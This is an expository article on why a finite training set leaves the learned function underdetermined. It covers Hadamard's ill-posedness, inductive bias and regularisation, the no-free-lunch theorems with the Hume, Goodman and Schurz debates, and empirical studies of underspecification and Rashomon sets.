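# Why a training set does not determine the function to be learned, and how prior knowledge fills the gap

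## What does a training set tell a learner, and what does it leave open?

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a computer program infers a rule from examples, each of which pairs an input with the correct output. The examples are finite, but the rule must also cover new inputs. Many rules usually fit every example but give different outputs for new inputs, so the program's predictions depend partly on assumptions that do not come from the examples. Ting (2025), in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, traces this difficulty to David Hume's 1748 problem of induction, the question of what justifies a step from observed cases to unobserved ones.

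### The parts of a learning problem

In *A Gentle Start*, from their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) imagine a newcomer to a Pacific island who has never eaten a papaya and wants to predict which ones in the market will be tasty. Each papaya is an input x, made up of features such as colour and softness, and the newcomer's verdict after eating it is the output y, 1 for tasty and 0 for not tasty. The newcomer is the learner, but a computer program could do the same job.

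The target function is the unknown rule that links colour and softness to taste. The training set, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), consists of the papayas eaten so far, each with a verdict on its taste. The learner also needs a hypothesis class, the set of functions that its method can return. For papayas this might be every rule of the form "tasty if the colour lies between these two shades and the softness between these two limits". A loss function ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. Here it can be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise; for numerical outputs the usual choice is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value.

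Two averages of the loss matter, and the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) defines them side by side. The training error of a function h is its average loss on the examples in hand:

L̂(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The expected loss L(h) is the average loss over all the papayas the island could supply, each weighted by its probability. The goal is a small expected loss, but the learner can compute only the training error because nobody knows the distribution of papayas. Taste may also vary among fruits that look and feel identical. *Learning from Examples as an Inverse Problem* (De Vito, Rosasco and colleagues, 2005) notes that the best rule under squared loss then predicts the average output for each input, and that average serves as the target function.

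A notebook that lists the verdict on every papaya eaten so far has a training error of zero (as long as no two identical fruits got different verdicts), but it is useless for a fruit that is not in it. The learner therefore needs a held-out test, which means putting some examples aside, fitting a rule to the rest, and measuring the rule's error on those put aside. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard vocabulary, in which a model generalises if it does well on both sets and overfits if it does well only on the training set. But the test papayas come from the same market as the training papayas, so a good test score does not guarantee that the rule will work on shifted data, such as another variety of papaya on another island.

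### Hadamard's three conditions

Mathematicians call this kind of problem ill-posed, meaning that it fails at least one of three conditions: a solution exists, it is unique, and it is stable, changing only slightly when the data change slightly. A problem that meets all three is well-posed. The idea goes back to Jacques Hadamard's 1902 paper on the equations of physics. Almasy (2007), in *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics*, finds only existence and uniqueness in that paper, dates Hadamard's emphasis on stability to later work, and credits Richard Courant with first stating all three conditions together. Bertalan, Kevrekidis and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven, ML-assisted Approaches to Problem Well-Posedness*, attribute all three to the 1902 paper.

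Learning is an inverse problem, in which one works backwards from effects to causes, and such problems are typically ill-posed. Anyone who knows the target function can easily compute its values at the n training inputs, but the learner has to infer the whole function from those n values.

If two identical papayas have opposite labels, no function fits both, but the learner can still choose a function with the smallest training error. It is a harder problem when more than one function fits the examples. For instance, three training examples with inputs 0, 1 and 2 and outputs 0, 1 and 2 lie on the straight line f(x) = x. Adding x(x − 1)(x − 2) to f(x), or subtracting it, gives two curves that also pass through all three points, because this product is zero at exactly those three inputs.

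| Function | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 0.5 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.875 | 9 | 28 |
| x − x(x − 1)(x − 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.125 | −3 | −20 |

All three functions are consistent, meaning that they agree with every training example and so have zero training error. Adding any other multiple of x(x − 1)(x − 2) gives another consistent function, so the problem is underdetermined, meaning that functions that differ on new inputs can fit the same data. In imaging, Almasy uses the term "invisible object" for one that leaves no trace in the image, so that adding it to any solution yields another solution. The product x(x − 1)(x − 2) is invisible in this sense to examples at 0, 1 and 2. A fourth example at x = 3 would make it visible, but x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) would still be invisible, and a similar product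 exists for any finite number of points.

Bertalan and colleagues studied this freedom by training neural networks to satisfy the equation of a frictionless oscillator, x″ = −x, with the oscillator's starting position fixed but not its starting speed. They repeated the training 150 times, each time from different random starting weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The runs produced a family of waves that passed through the same starting point with different slopes. A statistical analysis found that the 150 solutions varied mainly along one dimension, which matches the one quantity left open. When the researchers left the starting position open as well, they found two dimensions. Within each family, the wave a run produced depended on its random starting weights, not on the data or the equation.

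The third condition, stability, often fails in practice too. In the lecture *Learning as the Prototypical Inverse Problem*, Poggio (2014) fits ten samples exactly with a tenth-degree polynomial. When the points move slightly, the curve changes a lot in places. A simpler polynomial misses some of the points but hardly changes when they move.

De Vito and colleagues point out that if a problem has finitely many unknowns and a unique solution, the solution depends continuously on the data, so Hadamard's third condition technically holds. But a small change in the data can still change the solution greatly, and the problem is then called ill-conditioned. Suppose a learner draws a straight line through the points (1, 1) and (1.01, 1.01). The line is y = x, and the prediction at x = 10 is 10. If the second output rises by 0.01, an error that any measurement might contain, the slope doubles and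 the prediction becomes 19. *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (Li, 2026) gives a general bound for systems of linear equations. The relative error in the solution is at most the relative error in the data times a "condition number", which is about 400 for these two points.

### Inductive bias

More data of the same kind does not always help. Poggio and Girosi (1989), in *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*, give the telephone directory as an extreme example. Memorising every name and number in it does not help someone guess a new subscriber's number, because the numbers are unrelated to the names. A papaya's taste is easier to predict only because fruits that look and feel alike tend to taste alike. This prediction assumes smoothness, meaning that small changes in the input produce small changes in the output. Poggio and Girosi consider smoothness one of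 the weakest and most general assumptions that make learning possible. A researcher may know something stronger, such as that the function is linear or never negative.

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell named such assumptions biases, and the current term is inductive bias. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) gives his definition, in which a bias is anything besides agreement with the examples that leads a learner to pick one rule rather than another. The definition covers biases that come from prior knowledge, meaning what the researcher knows about the problem before seeing the training set, as well as those that come from habit or convenience.

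Gordon and desJardins illustrate the point with toy blocks. A learner has to work out which blocks will stay put on a table from two examples: a small blue cube, which is stable, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. A learner that prefers to describe blocks by size and colour may conclude that small blue blocks are stable, while one that uses only shape may conclude that cubes are. Both rules fit both examples, yet they give opposite answers for a small blue sphere. Shape is the better guide, but the two examples don't show that.

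An inductive bias can exclude functions or merely rank them. A restriction removes some functions from the hypothesis class, so that the method can never return them. A preference keeps them available but places them lower. The usual way to express a preference is regularisation, which adds a penalty to the error. The learner then minimises

Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λR(f)

where R(f) measures something undesirable about the function, such as how sharply it bends, and the number λ sets how much that matters compared with the fit.

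The three points from the table show the difference between a restriction and a preference. Let the candidates be the curves x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2), one for each value of c. A restriction to straight lines leaves only c = 0. A penalty on bending also picks c = 0, since every candidate fits the three points equally well and the line does not bend. Suppose a fourth example arrives at x = 3 with the output 9, which lies on the curve with c = 1. The restricted learner still predicts 3 there, whatever else it sees, while the penalized learner moves its prediction toward 9. If R(f) is the integral of the squared second derivative from x = 0 to x = 3, the penalty is 108λc² and the misfit is 36(c − 1)², and their sum is smallest at c = 1/(1 + 3λ). With λ = 1, the prediction at x = 3 rises from 3 to 4.5. Ten such examples would bring it to about 7.6.

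More data can therefore weaken the effect of a mistaken preference, but no amount of data can correct a mistaken restriction. The distinction is not sharp, because a researcher can also set an upper limit on R(f) and exclude every function that exceeds it. Poggio describes the close mathematical link between this approach and the penalty.

Bayesian statistics expresses the same ideas in terms of probability. A prior assigns each candidate function a probability before the data arrive. The posterior is the function's probability given the data, and it is proportional to the prior times the probability of the data if that function were the true one. Poggio and Girosi show that if the noise and the prior are both Gaussian (bell-curve), the function with the highest posterior probability is the one that minimises squared error plus a smoothness penalty. A restriction corresponds to giving the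 excluded functions a prior of zero, so their posterior is also zero whatever the data.

### Two other meanings of "bias"

In statistics, bias is the gap between a method's average prediction, taken over many possible training sets, and the truth. Variance is how much the predictions differ from one training set to the next. Course notes from the University of Washington explain how to estimate both by repeatedly sampling new training sets from one large set. A strong inductive bias does not always produce a large statistical bias. A method that fits only straight lines has a strong inductive bias, but its statistical bias can be zero if the target function is a straight line. If the target is curved, the method's statistical bias is large, though its inductive bias is unchanged.

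Social bias is systematic unfairness towards a group of people. A hiring model may have it because the training set records past discrimination. A model that fits those records closely will reproduce the discrimination, so a better fit does not remove the bias. From here on, "bias" without an adjective means inductive bias.

### Where a researcher's knowledge enters

Few researchers write down their assumptions as a list. Most of the assumptions come in with ordinary design decisions, and Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, warn that these may contain assumptions nobody has recognised. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, go through the places where this happens in physics, and most of them are common to all supervised learning:

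- The choice of inputs. A newcomer who records only colour and softness has assumed that a papaya's weight does not matter. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's newcomer makes this choice from experience with other fruits.
- The hypothesis class. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, assume that neighbouring pixels are related. A known physical law can narrow the class much further.
- The loss. Squared error makes one large miss cost more than several small ones, which is sensible only if large misses really are worse.
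- The penalty. A penalty on the absolute size of a model's weights favours models in which most weights are zero, while a penalty on their squares favours weights that are all small.
- Added or transformed data. An astronomer who adds rotated copies of each galaxy image, with the label unchanged, builds in the knowledge that a galaxy's orientation in the picture has no bearing on its type.
- The starting weights. They can be random, as in the oscillator experiment, or they can come from pretraining, in which the researcher first trains the model on a large body of other data.

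## Why can no rule choose among the functions that fit without an assumption?

Each of these design decisions adds an assumption to the data. A short count shows why no neutral rule can pick the right function from the examples alone.

### Counting what remains

Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, both finite, as they are on any digital computer. A function assigns one of the k outputs to each input, so there are kⁿ functions. A training set with m different inputs fixes the function's values at those inputs and leaves the other n − m values free, so k^(n−m) functions are consistent with it. Requiring a particular output at one unseen input fixes one more value and leaves k^(n−m−1) functions, whichever output is chosen. The consistent functions therefore divide equally among the k possible outputs at every unseen input.

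However a learning rule uses the examples, it receives the same ones from all k^(n−m) functions that fit them, so it makes the same predictions for all of these functions. At any unseen input, its prediction is right for exactly one in k of them.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give a small example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Someone wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N) from three yes-or-no features: its temperature, colour and smell. These features allow eight kinds of bowl. After the person has tasted six of them, two are left to predict, and 2² = 4 functions fit the six results. The table shows the share of wrong predictions for two of the possible guesses.

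| True verdicts on the two unseen bowls | Error of the guess N, N | Error of the guess N, T |
|---|---|---|
| N, N | 0 | 1/2 |
| N, T | 1/2 | 0 |
| T, N | 1/2 | 1 |
| T, T | 1 | 1/2 |

Each of the four possible guesses is entirely right for one of the four functions, half right for two and entirely wrong for one.

### A line and a cubic modulo 19

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a larger example. The inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19, which wraps round to 0 after 18. The learner observes that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). By the count above, 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) fit these observations, and each of the 19 possible values of f(0) occurs in 19^15 of them.

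The line f₁(x) = x fits all three observations and gives 0 at input 0. The cubic f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits them too, because the product is zero at all three inputs. At input 0 the product is −352, which equals 9 modulo 19, so the cubic gives 9.

Most people would choose the line, and they can give a reason. There are only 19² = 361 lines, compared with 19^4 = 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. Any two observations fit some line, but a third has only one chance in 19 of falling on that line by accident, so the fit looks like evidence. Fitting the larger class gives no such evidence, because any three outputs at these inputs fit 19 of its polynomials, which together give every possible value at input 0.

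But the cubic also belongs to a class of 361 functions, those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Three arbitrary observations have the same one chance in 19 of fitting a member of this class. Ebtekar and colleagues admit that they defined the class by the leading terms of a function already known to fit, which may seem like cheating, but they ask what makes the lines better, apart from an intuitive preference for them. A learner that uses lines does well if the target is f₁ and badly if it is f₂, and the reverse is true of a learner that uses the other class.

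Preferring polynomials of low degree is not a safe general rule either. The function that rounds its input down to a multiple of ten is easy to describe, but it is zero at ten inputs, so a polynomial modulo 19 needs a degree of at least ten to match it.

### What a uniform prior learns

A Bayesian might try to avoid favouring any function by giving all kⁿ of them the same prior probability. The examples rule out every function that disagrees with them and leave the rest equally probable. The posterior probability of any particular output at an unseen input is then k^(n−m−1)/k^(n−m) = 1/k, the same as its prior probability. In the modulo-19 case, the probability that f(0) = 0 is 1/19 before the first example and after three, and it would still be 1/19 after eighteen examples that all lay on the line f(x) = x. Although it favours no single function, this prior treats it as certain that the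 function's value at one input has no bearing on its value at another.

Ebtekar and colleagues describe the same calculation as a toy model of evolution. In an infinite population, each creature is born with a fixed function from the 19 inputs to the 19 outputs. Each day brings one input, and only the creatures that give the right output survive. After three days, all survivors are right about 4, 8 and 11. If the initial population contained every function in equal proportions, only one in 19 of these survivors lives through the fourth day.

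A held-out test does not help. If a researcher draws functions at random from those that fit the three examples and tests each on two further inputs, on average one in 361 passes. A function that passes gives the correct output for five inputs, but its values at the other fourteen are still random.

### Wolpert's theorem

David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute proved the general result, now called the no-free-lunch theorem. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), he summed it up loosely by saying that, for any two learning algorithms A and B, A has the lower expected error on as many targets as B does.

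Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, gives a more exact statement. Let f be the target function, d a training set with m examples, and h the function that the algorithm returns for d. The error C counts only inputs q that do not occur in d:

C(f, h, d) = Σ π(q) ℓ(h(q), f(q)) / Σ π(q)

Both sums run over the inputs outside the training set, π(q) is the weight of input q, and ℓ is the loss. For a given target f, let P(C = c | f, m) be the probability that the algorithm has error c after m examples. The theorem is that, for each value of c, the sum of P(C = c | f, m) over all targets f is the same for every learning algorithm. Dividing this sum by the number of targets gives an average with all targets weighted equally, so all algorithms have the same average error and the same spread of errors around it. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer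 and 0 for a right one, the average error is 1 − 1/k, or one half when there are two outputs. In a second version, Wolpert fixes one training set and gives all targets the same prior probability, and again every algorithm has the same distribution of errors.

Two conditions apply. The process that produces the examples must not depend on the target's values at inputs outside the training set. The loss must also be homogeneous, which means that every prediction gives the same losses, in some order, across all the possible outputs. A loss of 1 for each mistake meets this condition, but squared error does not. If the possible outputs are 0, 1 and 2, the average loss is 2/3 for predicting 1 and 5/3 for predicting 0. Under squared error, a learner that always predicts middling values therefore beats one that always predicts extreme ones, though it has learned nothing from the examples.

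Wolpert leaves the training inputs out of the error because a learner can get those right from memory, but most learning theorists count them. In practice the difference is often tiny, since a new input is rarely identical to an old one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider 40 yes-or-no features with all combinations equally likely. With fewer than a million training examples, the two measures of expected error differ by less than about one in a million.

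In *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, Schurz (2019) gives a short proof for a simpler task, predicting a sequence of zeros and ones digit by digit. Any fixed method produces a pattern of right and wrong predictions on each sequence. Each pattern comes from exactly one sequence, because the method's prediction and whether it was right together determine each digit. There are 1,024 sequences of ten digits, so every method gets all ten digits right on one sequence, five right on 252 and none right on one, whether it predicts the most common digit so far or the rarest. If methods may also predict fractions, and score one minus the distance from the true digit, only their average scores over all sequences must be equal. For example, a method that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.5 on every digit of all 1,024 sequences.

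Another version of the theorem does not need an average. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove in their textbook that if the training set covers at most half of the possible inputs, then for every learner there is a target on which its expected error is at least a quarter, while some other learner makes no errors. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) gives this proof in a form that a computer can check.

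### Hume and Goodman

Hume argued that every inference from observed to unobserved cases relies on the principle that nature is uniform, and that nobody can justify this principle. Logic cannot establish it, because the future could differ from the past without contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because anyone who argues from past uniformity to future uniformity is already using the principle. Sterkenburg and Grünwald match the no-free-lunch theorem to the first half of this argument. Every learning rule does badly on some possible targets, so logic alone cannot prove that a rule will do well. A sceptic needs both halves of Hume's argument, but the theorem has no counterpart to the second.

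In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a different problem. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we extend the first pattern, we predict that emeralds first examined after the date will be green, but if we extend the second, we predict that they will be blue. Someone who accepts that the future will resemble the past still has to decide in which respect. The cubic modulo 19 poses the same problem, since it agrees with the line on everything observed and differs from it everywhere else.

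People who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green", so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to dismiss it. The textbook section *Limitations* gives a version of this symmetry without dates. Start with three yes-or-no features x, y and z. Let a be true when an odd number of them are true, b when exactly one of x and y is true, and c when exactly one of y and z is true. The rule "a" needs only one feature in the second vocabulary, but all three in the first. Conversely, y is true exactly when an odd number of a, b and c are true. A preference for simple rules therefore depends on the vocabulary, and this remains a difficulty for general measures of simplicity such as the length of the shortest computer program.

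### Cross-validation and its opposite

Researchers usually choose among learning methods by cross-validation. They test each method on different parts of the training set in turn, training it on the rest each time, and choose the method with the lowest total error. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines two scientists with the same list of methods. Scientist A uses cross-validation, while scientist B uses anti-cross-validation, choosing the method with the highest error. Both procedures are fixed ways of turning a training set into predictions, so both count as learning algorithms and the theorem applies to them. B therefore does as well as A when their results are averaged evenly over all targets.

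For example, suppose there are ten inputs with outputs 0 or 1, and the six in the training set all have the output 1. The list contains two methods, one that predicts the most common output in its training data and one that predicts the least common. When the scientists hold out each example in turn, the first method is always right and the second is always wrong. A therefore picks the first method and predicts 1 for the four unseen inputs, while B picks the second and predicts 0. Sixteen functions fit the training set. A does better on the five where most of the unseen outputs are 1, B does better on the five where most are 0, and they tie on the other six.

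Wolpert admits that no scientist would work as B does. In his view, the scientific method is to choose theories by how well they fit experiments done after the theories were written. Scientists argue about whether to prefer smooth functions or simple ones, but nobody argues about whether to prefer theories that fit later experiments. That preference must still correspond to some assumption about which targets are likely, and according to Wolpert nobody has ever stated that assumption formally.

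Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it is misleading to conclude that cross-validation is no better justified than its opposite, anti-cross-validation. Given a fixed list of methods and enough data drawn in the same way, cross-validation performs nearly as well as the best method on the list, while anti-cross-validation performs about as badly as the worst. This guarantee is relative to the list, much as *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) allows only a justification relative to a hypothesis class. The guarantee is compatible with the theorem because the best method on the list is hardly better than the worst when performance is averaged evenly over targets.

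### Are all functions equally likely?

Critics objected as soon as the theorem appeared that some functions occur more often than others in real problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who concluded that an even distribution over targets describes a random universe in which learning is impossible. It is no surprise that all algorithms perform equally well in such a universe, and we can infer little about our own universe from that result.

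Wolpert agrees that the real distribution is uneven, and that this is why some algorithms do better in practice. But Wolpert points out that knowing only that the distribution is uneven gives no reason to use one algorithm rather than another. One uneven distribution can favour the line modulo 19 as strongly as another favours the cubic. A researcher has to say how the distribution is uneven before using that to justify a choice of algorithm.

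Even a weak assumption can be enough if it is of the right kind. Suppose a learner gives only one chance in a thousand to the target being a line, and spreads the rest evenly over all functions. The first two examples make no difference, since any two points fit a line. Each further example on the same line multiplies the odds in favour of a line by 19. After five examples the probability of a line is about 87 percent, and after six it is over 99 percent. The assumption has to be about lines to have this effect. If the learner instead gave the same small chance to the class x³ − 4x² + ax + b, examples on the cubic would favour that class just as strongly.

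*Limitations* supports such an assumption by arguing that "because we can learn, the world cannot be random". Past success is strong evidence that the world has been regular so far. But using that regularity to make the next prediction assumes that it will continue, which Hume said experience cannot establish. The theorem also applies to learners that use past tasks to work out which functions to expect. So the objection is correct, but it is itself an assumption about the world.

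Wolpert asks the users of an algorithm to show that the real distribution favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert should first defend the even average, because the claim that all algorithms are equivalent rests on it. Even without the average, no single rule from data to predictions does well in every situation where some other rule does well. This weaker result is enough to show that the examples alone cannot determine the function.

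They also draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who thought that Hume had confused the claim that every inference needs some assumption with the claim that there is one assumption every inference needs. The second does not follow from the first. The newcomer on the island has to assume that papayas that look and feel alike taste alike, but does not have to assume that nature is uniform. A narrow assumption is easier to question and check than a sweeping one, though any check will depend on further assumptions.

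### Schurz and Wolpert on meta-induction

Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher at Düsseldorf, has tried to answer Hume without assuming anything about which targets are likely. He aims to show that a certain strategy is optimal, meaning that no other available method will do better in the long run. He thinks no one is close to an objective proof that induction is reliable.

The strategy, called meta-induction, is to predict a weighted average of the predictions of every accessible method in each round, with weights that depend on each method's success so far. Averaging is safer than copying the method with the best record, because two methods might take turns being right in such a way that whichever one the copier follows is wrong in the next round. Each would then be right half the time and the copier never. Results from online learning under expert advice, a part of machine learning, show that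 the weighted average's long-run success is at least as high as that of the best accessible method, whatever the sequence of events and even if one of the methods belongs to a clairvoyant. In the short run it may do slightly worse. Schurz then argues that ordinary induction has been the most successful method so far, which gives the meta-inductivist a reason to follow it. In Schurz's view, the argument avoids circularity because the case for meta-induction itself comes from mathematics.

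The no-free-lunch theorem implies, though, that meta-induction has the same average success as any other method. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that an average that weights all sequences equally gives probability zero to the set of all infinite sequences in which meta-induction beats inferior methods in the long run. Schurz sees no reason to exclude these sequences in advance, since there are uncountably many of them and they are the only ones in which intelligent prediction has any chance. There is also more than one way to weight possibilities equally. After ten 1s in a row, a prior that weights all sequences of zeros and ones equally gives another 1 a probability of 1/2, while a prior that weights all long-run frequencies of 1s equally gives it 11/12.

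Wolpert denies that the theorem depends on a belief in the even distribution, which is a mathematical tool for comparing algorithms. Averaging over all priors instead of all targets gives the same result. Wolpert also accepts the guarantee for meta-induction, as one of several "free lunches" that the theorem permits. Two methods can have the same average even if one of them sometimes wins by a large margin and only ever loses by a small one. But Wolpert doubts that this justifies using the method, because standard Bayesian decision theory considers only the expected loss. Scientists also consider few theories at a time and seldom switch between them, so a guarantee for a strategy that updates in every round has little bearing on what they do.

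Schurz answers that averaging over priors gives the even distribution again. If every probability p of a 1 between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the expected probability is ∫₀¹ p dp = 1/2. Schurz also rejects Wolpert's charge that he recommends the prior over frequencies. Wolpert had also shown that for some priors anti-cross-validation succeeds where cross-validation fails. Schurz grants this but notes that the guarantee for meta-induction covers only accessible methods. A meta-inductivist with access to anti-cross-validation's predictions would come to follow them wherever they succeeded.

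Schurz seems to be right about the average over priors, but this does not provide a neutral rule, because both sides accept that nobody can prove induction reliable without assuming something about the world. Meta-induction also needs many rounds of feedback and a supply of methods to draw on, so it helps little in choosing among functions that already fit. After the three examples modulo 19, the line and the cubic both fit perfectly, so a meta-inductivist would give them equal weight. A fourth example would separate the two, but 19^15 functions would still fit all four examples.

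## How much do models that fit equally well disagree in practice?

The counts in the previous section include every possible function. Real training methods return only some of these, so trained models might agree far more often than the counts suggest. Researchers can check this by training several models that fit equally well and comparing their predictions.

### Retraining with a new random seed

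D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) made such comparisons in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, for systems that classify photographs, read medical images, process text and predict traits from genes. They use "pipeline" for the whole procedure that turns a training set into a model, and they call a pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on a held-out test. Doing well on a held-out test is a stricter standard than fitting the training set, and the notebook of papaya verdicts would not meet it.

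They train the same model several times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They confirm that the resulting models have nearly equal held-out accuracy, then give each one a stress test, which checks behaviour that matters in use but that an ordinary held-out test does not cover. A stress test may use shifted data, compare results across groups of people, or alter an input in a way that should not change the output.

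The sign of underspecification is that models from the same pipeline score differently on a stress test. A poor score alone is not enough to show it, because all the models may score poorly for the same reason. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge to be cancerous, and one skin-cancer classifier came to rely on the marks. Since the marks also predict the diagnosis in held-out images, any model trained for accuracy on such images would tend to use them, whatever its seed.

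For photographs, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection. Held-out accuracy averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. They repeated the experiment with 30 copies of BiT, a larger model pretrained on a much bigger set of images. The stress tests used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, and corrupted versions of the ImageNet test photographs. The table gives the average accuracy in percent and the standard deviation among the copies.

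| Test images | ResNet-50: average | ResNet-50: deviation | BiT: average | BiT: deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

The spread in accuracy among the 50 ResNet-50 copies is more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the scores on pixelated images follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies would be about 11 points apart. Nobody could have picked the best copy from the ordinary test, because accuracy on ordinary images had no clear correlation with accuracy on corrupted ones. The larger model was more accurate on every test, but its copies still varied.

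Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 16 percent of the ordinary images and 51 percent of the ObjectNet images. The ObjectNet figure is high partly because the copies did badly on those images, and two models that are both wrong often choose different wrong labels. But some copies were also systematically better than others on ObjectNet, with accuracies that differed by more than random scatter in the errors would produce (p = 0.002). This was not true on ordinary images (p = 0.203).

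The same thing can happen with simple linear models. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. Some variants nearly always occur together, so researchers group them and use one representative from each group. The choice hardly affects accuracy in the population that supplied the data, but a representative that predicts the trait only because it occurs alongside the variant that matters may not occur alongside it in other populations. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye from British data, each with different representatives. All did about equally well on other British participants, but their accuracy varied much more on participants classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between performance in the two populations was 0.135, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The standard rule for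 choosing representatives did slightly better than random choice on the British participants and no better on the "non-British" ones.

The evidence from medical images is more mixed. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier also seemed to vary more within some skin types, but chance could explain much of that variation.

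For text, the researchers made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, and trained each to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All were between 96.0 and 96.5 percent accurate. They differed more in how much they relied on stereotypes. The correlation between a version's tendency to link an occupation with women and the real share of women in that occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

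### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this situation the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, give the usual definition of a Rashomon set. If ĥ is the function in the hypothesis class H with the smallest training error, the set is

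R(ε) = {h ∈ H : L̂(h) ≤ L̂(ĥ) + ε}

The Rashomon set contains every function in the class H whose training error is within ε of the lowest in the class. If some function in H fits the training data perfectly and ε is zero, the set contains exactly the functions consistent with the data. A positive ε also admits functions with slightly more errors, which is reasonable when the data are noisy. Some researchers use held-out error instead of training error.

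Predictive multiplicity means that models in a Rashomon set give different predictions for the same input. One way to measure it is ambiguity, which Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, define as the share of held-out inputs on which at least two models in the set disagree:

Amb(R) = (1/n) Σ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h′(xᵢ) for some h, h′ in R]

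The bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Singh and Castillo instead use self-consistency, the probability that two models drawn at random from the set agree on an input. A third measure is the conflict ratio, the share of models in the minority on a yes-or-no prediction. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies selling high-risk AI systems in the European Union let their customers check this ratio for each person the system assesses.

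These measures can give very different impressions of how much models disagree. Suppose that on each input, exactly one of 100 models disagrees with the other 99. The ambiguity is then 100 percent, although two random models agree 98 percent of the time and the conflict ratio is 1 percent.

Researchers can list the whole Rashomon set for some simple classes, such as small decision trees. For linear classifiers, they can calculate the ambiguity of the full set by optimisation, without listing its members. They can also search a set for models with a particular property, such as similar error rates for men and women. For neural networks an exact calculation is infeasible, so they retrain the network many times and keep the models that perform well. This finds only models that the training procedure reaches, so it may understate the disagreement.

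Frohnapfel and colleagues measured this shortfall on artificial data. For half of the inputs, the two possible labels were equally likely, so ideally the good models would split evenly on them. But 10,000 decision trees, trained with varied settings on the same 8,000 examples, mostly agreed on these inputs, presumably because chance patterns in the shared training set biased them all the same way. Just 200 trees, each trained on its own random resample of 800 examples, disagreed much more. The researchers found a similar effect in US survey data on employment. They used a generous margin, including models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best. Still, the result suggests that experiments that vary only the seed, like those of D'Amour and colleagues, underestimate how much models disagree.

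### Training randomness and forecasts

To find out which chance element of training matters most, Apicella and colleagues trained sets of 100 neural networks in which only one element varied: the starting weights, the order of the examples, or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, average accuracy was about 86 percent and hardly varied between runs. Ambiguity still reached about 50 percent, meaning that at least two of the near-best networks disagreed on about half of the images. On Fashion-MNIST, an easier collection of clothing pictures, accuracy was about 93 percent and ambiguity was mostly below 20 percent.

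Larger sets of good models did not always disagree more. On three datasets of numerical measurements, varying the starting weights generally produced fewer networks within the margin of the best than varying the order of examples or the dropout did, but those networks disagreed more. This is probably because networks with the same starting weights tend to learn similar functions, so a Rashomon set can be large and still contain little disagreement.

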